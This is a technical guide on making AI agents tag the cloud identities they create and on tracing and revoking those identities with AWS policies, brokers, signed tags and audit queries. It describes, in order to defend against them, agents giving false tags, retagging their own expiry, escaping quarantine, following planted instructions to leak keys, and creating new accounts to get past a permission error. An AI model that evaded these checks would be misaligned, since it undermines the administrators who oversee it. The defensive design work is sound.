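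Service control policies don't apply to every request. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, these policies don't affect the management account, from which a company runs its AWS organisation, so no agent should work there. They also don't restrict service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act for a customer. An agent can ask AWS to create such a role, but that request doesn't accept tags. The company can deny the request to agents that don't need it.

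### A present tag can still be useless

An agent could satisfy the policy by writing "unknown" in every field. The administrator who found role A a year later would then learn nothing from its tags.

The policy can do better by checking values. For the originating human, the condition under "Null" could become:

```
"StringNotLike": {
  "aws:RequestTag/originating-human": ["u-????", "standing:u-????"]
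}
```

Each question mark stands for one character. The statement rejects any value that fits neither pattern. It also rejects a missing tag, so it replaces the "Null" condition. "Unknown" would no longer pass, but "u-none" would, because the pattern doesn't require digits.

A fixed list works well for purpose codes. An example policy from AWS blocks the creation of an account if the cost centre is missing or is anything other than 1, 2 or 3. A company could list its purpose codes in the same way if there are few enough to fit within AWS's limit on policy length.

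A policy can also compare a tag in the request with information AWS already has about the caller. AWS's examples compare it with the caller's own tag. The same method could compare the originating human tag with the session's source identity, which the launching program set to u-4821. The policy would then reject any other staff number, even one belonging to a real employee.

AWS can't look up a value in the company's other systems, so some tests need a program:

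| Test on the request for role A | Can an AWS policy do it? | What a program would need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the purpose code on the approved list? | Yes, if the list is short | The list |
| Does the staff number have the right form? | Roughly | A stricter pattern |
| Does u-4821 belong to a current employee? | No | The staff directory |
| Is ticket CHG-2207 open? | No | The ticket system |
| Is the expiry within eight hours? | No | The current time |
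| Does it fall after the parent's expiry? | No | The parent's tags |

The expiry tag is the hardest to check. A pattern can check that its value is formatted as a date, but AWS can't check that the date falls within the next eight hours. If nothing else checked the date, role A could have an expiry of "2099-12-31T17:00:00Z", satisfy the policy and last for 73 years.

### A broker that creates identities for agents

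A broker can run all of these tests because it is an ordinary program. For role A, it could work like this:

1. The build agent sends the broker its token, a purpose code and the permissions it wants for the role.
2. The broker checks the token's signature and takes the run, r-317, and the originating human, u-4821, from the token. It ignores anything the agent wrote in those fields.
3. It checks the staff directory, the ticket and the permissions allowed for that purpose code.
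4. It works out the latest permitted expiry and shortens the agent's request if necessary.
5. It creates the role with the four tags and returns the role's name to the agent.

The company then denies every agent permission to create roles and users, so only the broker can create them. This is simpler than the five-statement policy because it needs no conditions on the tags.

AWS's log will list the broker as the creator of every role, the same problem that shared accounts have. The broker therefore has to record the agent's own identity, here agent-role-build, as the parent. Role A still counts as an agent-created identity, since it exists only because the agent asked for it.

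The broker also needs permission to create identities across the company's systems, so an attacker who took it over could do great damage. If it stops working, agents can't create identities until somebody repairs it. It also needs separate code for each platform. A company whose agents create hundreds of identities a day has more reason to build a broker than one whose agents create a few roles a week, which may do better with the AWS policy and a daily report of expiry dates that are too late.

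Borah puts this kind of automation at the top of a five-stage maturity scale, where the company's systems handle registration, ownership and expiration at creation without a person's involvement. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents, and the scale is a proposal that isn't based on measurements. The order still makes sense, because a program can't assign an owner or purpose until the company has decided what those fields mean.

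### Access key C

The policy can't require tags on access key C. AWS's list of taggable items in its identity service includes users, roles and server certificates, but not access keys. Its permissions reference has no action for tagging a key, and a request to create a key does not accept tags. The four fields therefore have to stay on service account B.

AWS can still check B's tags when the sub-agent asks for the key. The company could add this statement:

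```
{
  "Sid": "KeysOnlyForTaggedUsers",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "iam:CreateAccessKey",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "aws:PrincipalTag/PrincipalType": "Agent" },
    "Null": { "aws:ResourceTag/agent-id": "true" }
  }
}
```

"RequestTag" refers to a tag in the request, while "ResourceTag" refers to a tag that the user already has. The statement lets an agent create keys only for users tagged with an agent ID, so the agent can't add a key to an employee's account or to a service account that predates the policy. Adding such a key would be an easy way to gain lasting access without creating a new identity.

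AWS allows a user two access keys, so the company could give B two extra tags, each recording a key's identifier, which is not secret, and the run that created the key. Adding these tags requires a separate request after the key exists, so a broker is the best place to do it.

### What other platforms allow

Most platforms let a company attach information to an identity, but fewer can refuse an identity that lacks it. Built-in expiry usually applies to credentials, not to the identity itself.

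| Platform | What can hold custom information | Can the platform require it at creation? | Built-in expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Roles and users, but not access keys | Yes, for roles and users | Role sessions, but not roles, users or access keys |
| Microsoft Entra | Agent identities and applications, through custom security attributes | A sponsor for agent identities, but administrators assign attributes separately | Secrets and certificates, but not the identity |
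| Google Cloud | Service accounts, through tags and descriptions, but not their keys | Not with a simple rule for all four fields, so a broker is safer | New keys, if an administrator sets a limit, but not accounts |
| Kubernetes | Service accounts, through labels and annotations | Yes, with an admission rule | Tokens, but not accounts |
| GitHub | Only names, titles and descriptions | No | App tokens and some personal tokens, but not deploy keys |
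| OAuth dynamic client registration | Standard fields, plus others that the server accepts | Only if the server's operator requires it | Client secrets, if the server sets a date, but not the registration |

GitHub, which stores and manages software code, is the weakest at refusing untagged identities. A deploy key gives a program access to one code repository and never expires by default. An agent with the right permission can add one, and the only place for a tag is the key's title. A title such as "sub-agent:r-318 u-4821 CHG-2207" would fit, but GitHub won't check it. The company would need to create deploy keys through a broker and search regularly for titles in the wrong format.

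Platforms often add features, so a company should test its own setup before relying on any row in the table. It can do this in a few minutes by sending one untagged request.

### OAuth clients that register themselves

OAuth client D differs from the other identities because a program can create an OAuth client at a company the program's owner has never dealt with. Under RFC 7591, an IETF standard from 2015, the program sends a description of itself to a service's registration address, and the service can register it without a person involved. Some services require a token first, as D's vendor did, while others accept registrations from anyone.

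The standard has fields for the client's name, contact details and software version, but none for a run or an originating human. The sub-agent could add its own:

```
{
  "client_name": "reporting-db-move",
  "grant_types": ["client_credentials"],
  "agent_id": "sub-agent:r-318",
  "expiry": "2026-10-07T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The vendor might reply:

```
{
  "client_id": "d-7f3a",
  "client_secret": "(secret)",
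  "client_secret_expires_at": 0,
  "client_name": "reporting-db-move",
  "grant_types": ["client_credentials"]
}
```

The server accepted the registration but dropped the agent ID and expiry. RFC 7591 requires servers to ignore fields they don't understand, so the sub-agent gets no error. The zero in `client_secret_expires_at` means that the client's secret never expires. The server must also return everything it has registered, so a program can detect the loss by comparing the reply with the request.

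The company can control the token that D's registration required, though it can't make the vendor refuse D. If only a broker can read that token, the broker can save the four fields and the client identifier in the company's own records when it registers D. If a service accepts registrations from anyone, the company would have to block or inspect the agent's connections to the registration address.

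MCP made dynamic registration more common. The protocol's early authorisation rules recommended it because an MCP client may need to connect to a server that its developer has never heard of. Each installation of the client could then leave a separate registration on every server it used.

The November 2025 version of MCP recommends client metadata documents instead, though it still permits dynamic registration. With this method, the client's identifier is the web address of a short document describing it. When the client asks for access, the server fetches the document and reads the client's name and permitted return addresses. The client doesn't have to register, so there is no registration to tag, expire or clean up.

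This reduces leftover identities but makes the client identifier less specific. Everyone who uses the same coding assistant may share one document, so the vendor can identify the product but not the run. The company has to record the run and the originating human in its own log, next to the token the agent received. It also has to revoke any long-lived tokens, which the document doesn't control.

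With metadata documents, an agent that can publish files on the company's website could also create an identity by writing a new document there and presenting its address as a new client. The creation check would then have to cover publishing, for example by allowing these documents only in one folder that agents can't change.

### Refuse, quarantine or report

The company has to decide what happens to a request without the tags.

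| Mode | Result of an untagged request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strict refusal | The identity never exists | Work stops until the agent supplies the tags |
| Quarantine | The identity exists but can't do anything | Jobs fail later, and somebody has to review the identity |
| Report | The identity works normally and an administrator gets an alert | Untraceable access continues until she acts |

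Strict refusal delays agents less than people. An employee might need an hour to find the right code, whereas an agent can correct its request and resend it in seconds. However, an agent may react to a refusal by looking for a way around it. Dern's cost-cutting agent created a service principal because it had met a permission error. The error message should therefore identify the missing field, and the agent's instructions should explain where to find its value. In an example from Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, the refusal includes the exact expression that failed, and a broker can return an even clearer message.

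Quarantine suits platforms that can tag an identity only after creating it. Microsoft describes an approval attribute for agents with values such as "New", "In_Review" and "HR_Approved". An access policy lets only agents marked "HR_Approved" reach HR systems, so a new agent can't use them until somebody has reviewed it.

AWS can do something similar with a permissions boundary, a policy that sets the most a role or user can ever do. The company could write a boundary called "quarantine" that denies every action, and add a third condition to each of the four tag statements:

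```
"StringNotLike": {
  "iam:PermissionsBoundary": "arn:aws:iam::*:policy/quarantine"
}
```

AWS refuses the request only if all three conditions hold, so it would accept an untagged role if the agent attached the quarantine boundary to it. The agent could then continue the rest of the job while a person reviewed the role. The company must also deny agents the permissions to remove or replace a boundary, or agents could release their own roles from quarantine.

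Quarantining identities makes failures harder to understand. The build agent would report that it had created role A, and the database move would fail an hour later when a program tried to use the role. Quarantined identities also pile up if nobody reviews them, so the sweep should delete them after a day or two.

Reporting untagged identities instead of refusing them is most useful for a limited time, to find out what a refusal would break. Reporting interrupts nothing, but an untagged role created at 02:00 could have full access until an administrator read the alert at 09:00, and she would then have to trace it without the tags. If agents produced 50 alerts a day, she might stop reading them.

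Strict refusal is the best permanent choice for identities that agents create, wherever the platform supports it. An employee can still create an untagged role in an emergency, because the AWS policy applies only to callers marked as agents.

### Introducing the check in stages

Turning on refusal everywhere at once could stop legitimate work. AWS warns that its example policy for secrets blocks CloudFormation, which creates a secret and then adds the tags. Any tool that adds tags after creation will fail a check made at creation, even if the finished identity would have had every tag.

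A safer introduction could run as follows:

1. **Mark the agents.** An administrator puts "PrincipalType: Agent" on every role that agents use. The policy can't match a role without this tag.
2. **Report for a month.** She searches CloudTrail for roles and users that agents created without the four tags. In Kubernetes, she can use the "Audit" setting, which records failures without refusing anything, and then "Warn", which also tells the caller. Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* lists both alongside "Deny".
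3. **Fix the tools.** Developers change the agents' tools so that the launching program supplies the run, the human and the ticket. They replace any tool that adds tags in a second step.
4. **Refuse in a test account.** The administrator sends one complete request, then five more that each omit one of the four tags or the agent tag. AWS should accept only the complete one.
5. **Extend the rule gradually.** AWS advises customers to move accounts under a new policy one at a time or in small groups.
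6. **Check values.** Once requests reliably contain the tags, the company adds patterns and lists, and later a broker if the volume justifies it.

A month of reporting will miss quarterly jobs, so the administrator should look for those separately. She should also repeat the tests whenever somebody edits the policy, because a misspelt tag name could block every agent or stop the rule from matching any.

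If the policy causes an outage, she should detach only that policy. Turning off service control policies would detach all of them, and AWS doesn't restore the attachments when she turns the feature back on.

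## Keeping the tags true, and carrying them between systems

The creation check can confirm that role A has an agent ID in the right format, but not that the ID identifies the right run. Suppose the build agent reuses yesterday's configuration file, containing "build-agent:r-309" and another engineer's staff number. Both values fit the patterns and refer to a real run and a real employee, so AWS creates the role. An administrator who later investigates role A would question the wrong engineer about the wrong run.

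An agent could also mistype a value, or follow a planted instruction to use another agent's name. Clearer instructions would make such errors rarer, but having something other than the agent supply most of the fields is safer.

### Who should write each field

| Field | Best source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | The platform or program that started the run | It assigned the run's identifier |
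| Originating human | The login or delegation token | The authorisation server checked who the user was |
| Creation reason | The agent, with checks | The agent decided that it needed the identity |
| Expiry | The company's policy | The date follows from the permitted maximum and the parent's expiry |

The creation reason is the exception because the sub-agent decided partway through the job that it needed service account B, and no other program had the reason. A program can still compare the purpose code with the ticket and the requested permissions. The agent may also request an expiry earlier than the policy's limit, but not a later one.

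A bug in an outside writer, such as the launching program, could put the wrong run on every identity it handles. The error would at least be consistent, so the company could find it and correct the tags from the register of runs. A planted web page also can't mislead the launching program, because the program never reads it.

### The permission that allows retagging

When the build agent creates role A with tags, AWS checks for two permissions, "iam:CreateRole" and "iam:TagRole". "iam:TagRole" also lets the agent tag roles that already exist. According to AWS's *tag-role*, a new tag overwrites any existing tag with the same key. The agent could therefore create role A with the correct tags at 09:00, then at 16:59 change its expiry tag to next year.

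Withholding "iam:TagRole" would also stop the agent from creating tagged roles. If CloudFormation lacks the permission, it retries the request without tags, according to an error message reproduced by AWS. The creation check would refuse the retry, but an account without the check could end up with an untagged role.

A simple rule against tagging any role that already has an agent ID might also block role A's creation, because AWS makes the condition for a resource's tags available in requests that create a tagged resource as well as in later ones. AWS's list of conditions for its identity service doesn't include one that tests whether a tagging request is part of a creation.

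AWS's *Securing resource tags used for authorization using a service control policy* avoids the problem by comparing the new tag with the caller's own tag. In the database move, the caller's tag would be a session tag, which lasts only as long as one session of a role. The launching program would open a session of agent-role-build with the session tag "agent-id: build-agent:r-317". This policy adapts AWS's example:

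```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "SameRunOnly",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:TagRole", "iam:UntagRole",
                 "iam:TagUser", "iam:UntagUser"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "iam:ResourceTag/agent-id": "${aws:PrincipalTag/agent-id}"
        },
        "Null": { "iam:ResourceTag/agent-id": "false" },
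        "ArnNotEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/tag-admin"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "OwnAgentId",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:TagRole", "iam:UntagRole",
                 "iam:TagUser", "iam:UntagUser"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "aws:RequestTag/agent-id": "${aws:PrincipalTag/agent-id}"
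        },
        "ForAnyValue:StringEquals": { "aws:TagKeys": ["agent-id"] },
        "ArnNotEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/tag-admin"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "TaggedCallersOnly",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:TagRole", "iam:UntagRole",
                 "iam:TagUser", "iam:UntagUser"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
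        "Null": { "aws:PrincipalTag/agent-id": "true" },
        "ForAnyValue:StringEquals": {
          "aws:TagKeys": ["agent-id", "originating-human",
                          "creation-reason", "expiry"]
        },
        "ArnNotEquals": {
          "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/tag-admin"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The role "tag-admin" is for the few people and programs that may correct tags, and no agent should be able to use it. "SameRunOnly" prevents a run from changing any tag on an identity that has a different agent ID. "OwnAgentId" prevents a caller from writing any agent ID except its own and from removing the agent ID tag. "TaggedCallersOnly" prevents employees and other callers without an agent ID from editing the four fields, though they can still edit other tags, such as a cost centre.

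| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Run r-317 creates role A with its own agent ID | Allow |
| Run r-317 changes role A's agent ID to "build-agent:r-309" | Refuse |
| Run r-317 removes role A's agent ID | Refuse |
| A later run, r-402, changes any tag on role A | Refuse |
| Run r-317 changes role A's expiry | Allow |

The last result is a gap. To close it, the company needs a copy of "OwnAgentId" for each of the other three fields, and the launching program has to supply those values as session tags too. An expiry of 2099 would then fail even at creation, because it would not match the session's. This is less flexible, because each session has only one reason and one end date. An agent that needs accounts for two purposes needs two sessions, and an engineer's extension has to go through "tag-admin".

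The tag "PrincipalType: Agent" also needs a copy of the statement. If the build agent could remove that tag from role A, the creation check would no longer apply to anything created under the role.

The launching program should open the sub-agent's session with its own agent ID, "sub-agent:r-318". Otherwise, AWS would treat role A's tag, "build-agent:r-317", as the caller's agent ID. The company should also deny agents the "sts:TagSession" permission, because an agent that could choose its own session tags could pass every comparison.

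With the operator "ForAnyValue", the policy refuses a request if at least one of its tag keys is on the list. AWS's *Multivalued context key examples* includes a policy that protects tags with "ForAllValues", which refuses a request only if every key is on the list. An agent could get past such a policy by adding a tag that isn't on the list to the same request.

These statements also count toward the policy size limit. AWS's original example, which protects one tag across four services, used 2,859 of the 5,120 bytes then allowed. AWS warns that the version in its documentation is not a complete solution and needs testing. The requests in the table above would make a good first test.

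A company that already has a broker is better off with a shorter rule. ConsoleMe, an open-source tool for managing AWS permissions, recommends reserving a prefix for sensitive tags and letting only named roles write them. The four fields could then have names such as "agentmeta-expiry", and only the broker could set them. This rule covers all the fields without session tags, but it makes the broker an even more valuable target.

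### Claimed, recorded and signed values

Protection against retagging preserves whatever value the tag had at the start, including a wrong one. How far to trust that value depends on how it got there:

| Value | Kind | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| B's purpose code, "read-reporting-db" | Claimed | The sub-agent's statement |
| B's parent identity and creation time | Platform-recorded | AWS's own record of the request it carried out |
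| "u-4821" in the engineer's token | Signed | The authorisation server's digital signature |

A signed value can become unsigned when a program copies it. For example, "u-4821" is signed in the token, but B's tag holds it without the signature. Anyone who reads the tag has to trust the program that copied the value and the rule that prevents changes to the tag.

A company can sign the tags. The broker would combine the four fields with B's permanent identifier, sign the result with a private key and store the signature in a fifth tag. One common type of signature is only 64 bytes long, so it fits easily. Anyone with the matching public key could then check the tags. The signed text has to include B's identifier, or an agent could copy a valid set of tags from another account. It should also include the time of signing, or an agent might restore B's old tags after an administrator had shortened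 B's expiry.

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key signed these values and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the values are true. If the sub-agent signed "read-reporting-db" and then used B to read billing records, the signature would still be valid. A thief with the broker's key could sign anything, and a signature doesn't stop an attacker from deleting the tags.

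Using several signers limits the damage from one stolen key. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, has separate signatures for an agent's developer, code package, operator and context. An attacker who steals the operator's key still can't substitute other code, because the code package has its own signature. For B, the authorisation server could sign the human's number and the register of runs could sign the agent ID.

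Who signs also matters. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "self-advertising", in which an agent describes its own abilities, with claims attested by an outside issuer, such as a company, a consortium or a certification body. An auditor's signature is better evidence than the agent's own if the auditor examined the agent carefully before signing, though it is mathematically no stronger.

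Inside one cloud account, platform-recorded values and protected tags are usually enough. Signatures are most useful to somebody who can't see the platform's records, such as an outside vendor.

### A separate copy in a log

Tags are part of the identity, so B's tags disappear when the sweep deletes B. If the vendor reports suspicious activity in November, an investigator will need to know which run created B and for whom. The company should therefore copy the record to a log when the identity is created.

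Each entry should contain B's permanent identifier, the four fields, the parent identity and the time. Every renewal, correction or deletion needs a further entry, so that an investigator can see what the expiry was on a given day. The platform's creation event should trigger the copy, because an agent might fail to send the entry itself. The log belongs in a separate account that agents can't write to, since an agent with administrator rights in its own account could delete a log there.

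The copy also lets a daily job detect retagging by comparing each identity's tags with its latest log entry. If B's tag is u-3310 but the log has u-4821, either someone changed the tag or the copying failed.

People with access to the log could still alter it. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, describes a way to detect this in a proposed protocol for agents. Each record contains the hash of the record before it:

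```
record(n) includes audit_id(n - 1)
audit_id(n) = hash(record(n))
```

If someone edits record 2, its hash no longer matches the value in record 3. The agent's records are also signed, so an attacker can't simply recalculate the later hashes without the key. But removing the newest records leaves no mismatch, so the company should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

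Hood wants any break in the chain treated as evidence of forgery or omission. That is too strong for a company's own log, where a crash between two entries could also cause a break, but a break is still a good reason to investigate.

### What the vendor never receives

Role A's tags exist only in AWS. When the sub-agent registered OAuth client D, AWS added no information about role A to the request, and no session tags or source identity. A token with nested actors could have carried the engineer's number and identified both runs, but only if the vendor accepted the company's tokens and kept their contents.

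Because of this loss, the vendor can't tell that an agent was involved or when D should end, and the customer's investigator may have only the client identifier from a vendor's alert, d-7f3a, to start with.

The company can restore the link for itself with a reference number. It could register D under the name "reporting-db-move-58213" and save the four fields in its log as record 58213. The vendor only has to preserve the name, which every registration system is likely to do, and it learns nothing about the engineer. The number should be random so that outsiders can't guess other record numbers. But the vendor still can't enforce the expiry or check who asked for D, because it can't read the company's log.

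### Proposals for a shared record

Several proposals would let another company read some of this information directly. The proposals closest to everyday practice involve SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management. Companies already use SCIM to create an employee's accounts in outside services and remove them when the employee leaves. Its standard schema covers users and groups but not agents, so a service without an agent type may have to represent an agent as a person.

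*SCIM Agent Schema* (Wahl, 2025) proposed a new type of SCIM record, AgenticIdentity, to represent an agent to a service. *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (Abbey and Cohen, 2025), a separate proposal by two people at the identity company Okta, also covers applications built around agents. *AI Agent Resource Extension for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Wahl, Zollner and colleagues, 2026) followed in June, written by people at Microsoft, Okta and Nextident. Cooperation between two large identity vendors makes support in products more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

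SCIM would also give the company a standard way to remove an agent's identity at the vendor. South says a delete request for the AgenticIdentity record formally ends the agent's life at the vendor, but calls the SCIM work on agents experimental. The record describes an agent, whereas D is a client that an agent created. SCIM permits extra fields, so a company and a vendor could agree to add the originating human, reason and expiry.

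*Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026) comes closer to the originating human field. Every chain of authority starts from a "human identity root", which represents the person responsible for the agent's actions. An agent can pass on only part of the authority it received, and each step can have an end date. The design avoids a global identifier for the person, which would help the engineer's privacy. But it doesn't define a data format, so two companies that follow it could still be unable to read each other's records.

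Hood's draft is much more specific. Every request must include an Agent-ID and an Owner-ID, and a server should refuse a request that has only the Agent-ID. The draft has the calling agent create the Request-ID, which is right in this unusual case because a number from the server could not show that the agent issued the request before the server received it.

Its fields still don't match the four-field policy closely. The Agent-ID is permanent, so it identifies an agent rather than a run, and the optional Task-ID would have to distinguish one job from another. The Owner-ID can belong to an organisation and resembles the sponsor more than the originating human. A change of owner also produces a new Agent-ID, so if a new sponsor took over the build agent in June, the agent's history would span two identifiers.

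Raskar and colleagues propose AgentFacts, signed documents that other systems can use to learn how to reach an agent and what it can do. The documents use Verifiable Credentials, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard format for signed statements. Some credentials would last less than five minutes so that outdated claims disappear quickly. A vendor could check one when the sub-agent registered D, but would need to keep a copy for any later audit. AgentFacts describe the agent's abilities in general terms, which wouldn't explain why it created D.

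| Proposal | Main fields | Status on 7 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wahl's SCIM schema | AgenticIdentity, a record of an agent's identity at a service | Individual draft; that version expired in February 2026 |
| Abbey and Cohen's SCIM extension | Agents and agentic applications | Individual draft, expired in April 2026 |
| Wahl, Zollner and colleagues' SCIM extension | An AI agent's identity in SCIM's data format | Draft from June 2026, valid until 7 December |
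| Beyer's architecture | Human identity root, agent identity, and delegation steps with scope, duration and conditions | Individual draft; that version expired on 3 October 2026 |
| Hood's AGTP identifiers | Agent, owner, session, task, request, response, action, evaluation, decision and audit IDs | Independent submission from May 2026, valid until 27 November |
| AgentFacts | Addresses, capabilities, authentication methods, monitoring settings and evaluations | Research proposal from 2025 |

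None of these is an adopted standard. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and publication there doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it. Drafts expire within six months unless someone renews or replaces them, and they carry the label "work in progress" on their front pages. A company that builds on one should expect field names to change.

A vendor's claim to support one of these drafts also doesn't show which fields its product keeps. The customer can find out by registering a test agent with all four values and reading the record back.

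## Using the tags in an audit and to revoke access

Once role A and service account B have reliable tags, an administrator can search for identities that should no longer exist and trace one that somebody is misusing. A routine audit needs four queries, three of which search the inventory, a list of existing identities and their tags. The administrator compiles the inventory from the cloud platform and the company's own records of outside registrations such as OAuth client D.

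### Four queries for a routine audit

The first query finds identities past their expiry:

```
for each enabled identity in inventory:
    if identity.expiry < now - sweep_interval:
        report identity
```

The result should be empty, because the sweep should already have disabled these identities. With an hourly sweep, B would appear only if it still worked after 18:00. If the result isn't empty, she should fix the sweep before cleaning up by hand.

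The second finds identities whose originating human has left:

```
for each enabled identity in inventory:
    number = identity.originating_human without "standing:"
    if staff_directory[number] is missing or has left:
        report identity and its sponsor
```

Few people leave within hours of making a request, so most results will be accounts that somebody extended or that a scheduled job created. The scheduled jobs are more urgent, because a job that runs on a former employee's standing instruction will keep creating identities until someone takes over the instruction or stops the job. She should give the sponsor a deadline to confirm each identity, because the work may still be needed.

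The third finds identities whose task has closed:

```
for each enabled identity in inventory:
    task = ticket_system[identity.task_reference]
    if task is missing or task.closed_at < now - 1 day:
        report identity
```

The extra day allows for engineers who close a ticket before the last checks finish. An identity whose ticket doesn't exist deserves more scrutiny than one whose ticket is closed, because an agent may have invented the reference. This query can't find identities whose tickets were left open by mistake.

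The fourth looks for identities that an agent created without the tags, so it starts from the creation log:

```
agents = all roles named "agent-role-*"
for each creation event in the log, oldest first:
    if event.caller is in agents:
        add event.new_identity to agents
        if event.new_identity still exists
           and lacks any of the four tags:
            report event.new_identity
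```

The "add" line matters because role A's name doesn't start with "agent-role-". A search only for creators with that prefix would find role A, which the build agent created, but not role B, which the sub-agent created under role A. The query reads the oldest events first, so role A is already in the set when the query reaches B's creation. An agent can also switch to an existing role that it didn't create, so a complete query would follow those switches too.

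### Comparing the inventory with the creation log

The first three queries can miss an identity that has no tags. If somebody removed B's tags, B would drop out of the list of expired identities and the audit would look cleaner than before. The creation log is a separate record, and removing a tag doesn't change it. The administrator should compare the two in both directions:

| Creation log | Inventory | Likely explanation |
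|---|---|---|
| Present | Present, with tags | Normal |
| Present | Present, without tags | The creation check missed it, or somebody removed the tags |
| Present | Absent | Somebody deleted it, or the inventory leaves out an account |
| Absent | Present | It is older than the log, or she searched the wrong part of the log |

An identity that is absent from both records will not show up in this comparison at all.

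AWS says that CloudTrail logs identity service events only in the US East (N. Virginia) region, under the source "iam.amazonaws.com". An administrator who searched the Frankfurt region would find no untagged roles and might conclude that none existed. She can guard against this by creating a harmless untagged role before the audit, using a test role named like an agent's, in an account without the creation check. If the fourth query doesn't report the untagged role, the query is broken.

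According to KodeKloud's training notes, *Demo CloudTrail*, the console's event history also covers only 90 days, which is too short for old accounts. For older events, the company needs either a trail, which is a CloudTrail setting that delivers events to storage, or the separate log copy that agents can't alter.

### What CloudTrail leaves out

Finding out what an identity has done is harder than finding out when it appeared. According to AWS, CloudTrail includes a role's tags mainly for management calls (those that create, change or delete resources) made with session tags. Role names therefore remain the main filter for other calls, including data events, which cover activity inside a resource, such as reading a file from storage.

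A search of CloudTrail for the agent ID "sub-agent:r-318" might therefore return the creation of B but no later reads from a storage bucket. The company also has to turn on logging for the data events it cares about, or there will be no entries to filter.

To work around the missing tags, the administrator can search the inventory for every identity with the agent ID "sub-agent:r-318", which gives her B's name, and then search CloudTrail for that name. Informative names make this easier, so the build agent should follow a naming pattern for the roles it creates, such as "agentmade-r317-reporting".

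For a role session, the tags are in the log entry that records the session's start. AWS explains that entries for later calls show only the role, not the user who assumed it. All of these entries contain the identifier of the session's temporary access key, so the auditor can match a later entry to the starting one and recover the tags. If the launching program set a source identity, she can also use that to find the engineer.

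AWS has offered a more direct solution. AWS's *CloudTrail Lake now supports event enrichment and expanded event size* (2025) announced that customers could add tags to logged events and, for example, list every deletion by identities with a particular tag. CloudTrail Lake is a service for storing and searching logs. The added tags have several gaps, according to AWS's *Enrich CloudTrail events by adding resource tag keys*:

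- They appear only in a CloudTrail Lake data store that the customer has set up for them. Ordinary trails and the event history don't include them.
- Events about deleted resources may lack them.
- A tag on the caller may be absent from an event if AWS didn't use it when deciding whether to allow the request.

CloudTrail Lake closed to new customers on 31 May 2026 and will receive only critical bug fixes and security updates, according to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*. AWS recommends CloudWatch, its monitoring service, which lets customers transform log entries as they arrive. A company that moves to CloudWatch should use a test event to check whether its agent IDs appear, and should keep searching by name until they do.

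### Tracing a stolen key

At 15:00 on the day of the database move, an alert reports that somebody has used access key C from an unfamiliar address. There may be a harmless explanation, such as a program that has moved to a new server. The administrator traces the key as follows:

1. **From C to B.** She looks up the key's identifier. AWS has a command that returns the user that owns a key, along with the time, region and service of its last use.
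2. **From B to run r-318.** B's agent ID is "sub-agent:r-318". She finds OAuth client D with the same agent ID in the company's records.
3. **From r-318 to r-317.** The register of runs shows that r-317 started r-318. B's parent identity is role A, and role A's own agent ID, "build-agent:r-317", confirms the link.
4. **From the runs to the engineer.** B's originating human is u-4821. She opens the restricted directory and calls the engineer, who says that the comparison of the two databases should run only on a company server.
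5. **From B to the task.** Ticket CHG-2207 is still open, so B has a reason to exist. Its purpose code is "read-reporting-db", but the logs show that the unknown user of C also tried to read the payroll database.

The payroll requests failed because B didn't have permission. The requests and the engineer's answer make theft or hijacking a much more likely explanation than the program having moved. The administrator reached this conclusion by comparing the tags with the logs and asking the engineer, because the tags couldn't show who was using the key.

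Without the tags, some of these steps would fail or take longer:

| Missing field | What fails | Slower alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | She can't go from B to r-318, or find D through their shared run | The log of B's creation, if the session name contains the run |
| Originating human | She doesn't know whom to call | The register of runs, if the company has kept the record |
| Creation reason | She can't tell whether reading payroll data fits B's purpose, or what work will stop if she disables B | The engineer, who may never have heard of B |
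| Expiry | She doesn't know when B should stop if nobody acts | B's creation time plus the company's maximum |

The parent identity is as useful here as the four required fields. Without it, she could still find B and D through r-318, but she might overlook role A, whose permissions could be used to replace either one.

She still can't tell whether someone stole C from the server or r-318 followed planted instructions and sent the key out. Disabling B might be enough if someone stole it, but if the run sent it out, everything r-318 touched is suspect, including D. At 15:05 she should assume the worse case, because restoring harmless access later is easier than recovering stolen data.

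### The order of revocation

The administrator should cut off access in this order:

1. Stop runs r-317 and r-318.
2. Disable role A, the parent identity.
3. Disable everything created under role A, level by level.
4. Invalidate tokens that would otherwise keep working.
5. Ask the vendor to disable D.
6. Test that access fails.

She should stop the runs first because an agent that is still running can undo the other steps. If she disabled B while r-318 was still running, the sub-agent might treat the failure as an error to fix and create another account, much as Dern's cost-cutting agent did after a permission error. She should also cancel any queued retries. If possible, she should pause the runs and save their history before shutting them down, since that history may show how the key leaked.

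C is an exception because somebody is using it while she works. If stopping the runs takes more than a minute or so, she or a colleague should deactivate C immediately. The sub-agent might make a replacement, but the later steps will find it.

**The administrator blocks role A next** because stopping the runs doesn't cancel the temporary credentials they held. If r-318 sent those credentials out along with C, the attacker could use role A to create identities without an agent. In AWS, the administrator attaches a policy to role A that denies every action. AWS says this affects credentials issued both before and after the change.

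AWS also has a button that revokes a role's active sessions, but it wouldn't be enough here. According to AWS, the resulting policy doesn't affect sessions that start after the click or requests signed with a user's long-term credentials, so it wouldn't stop key C.

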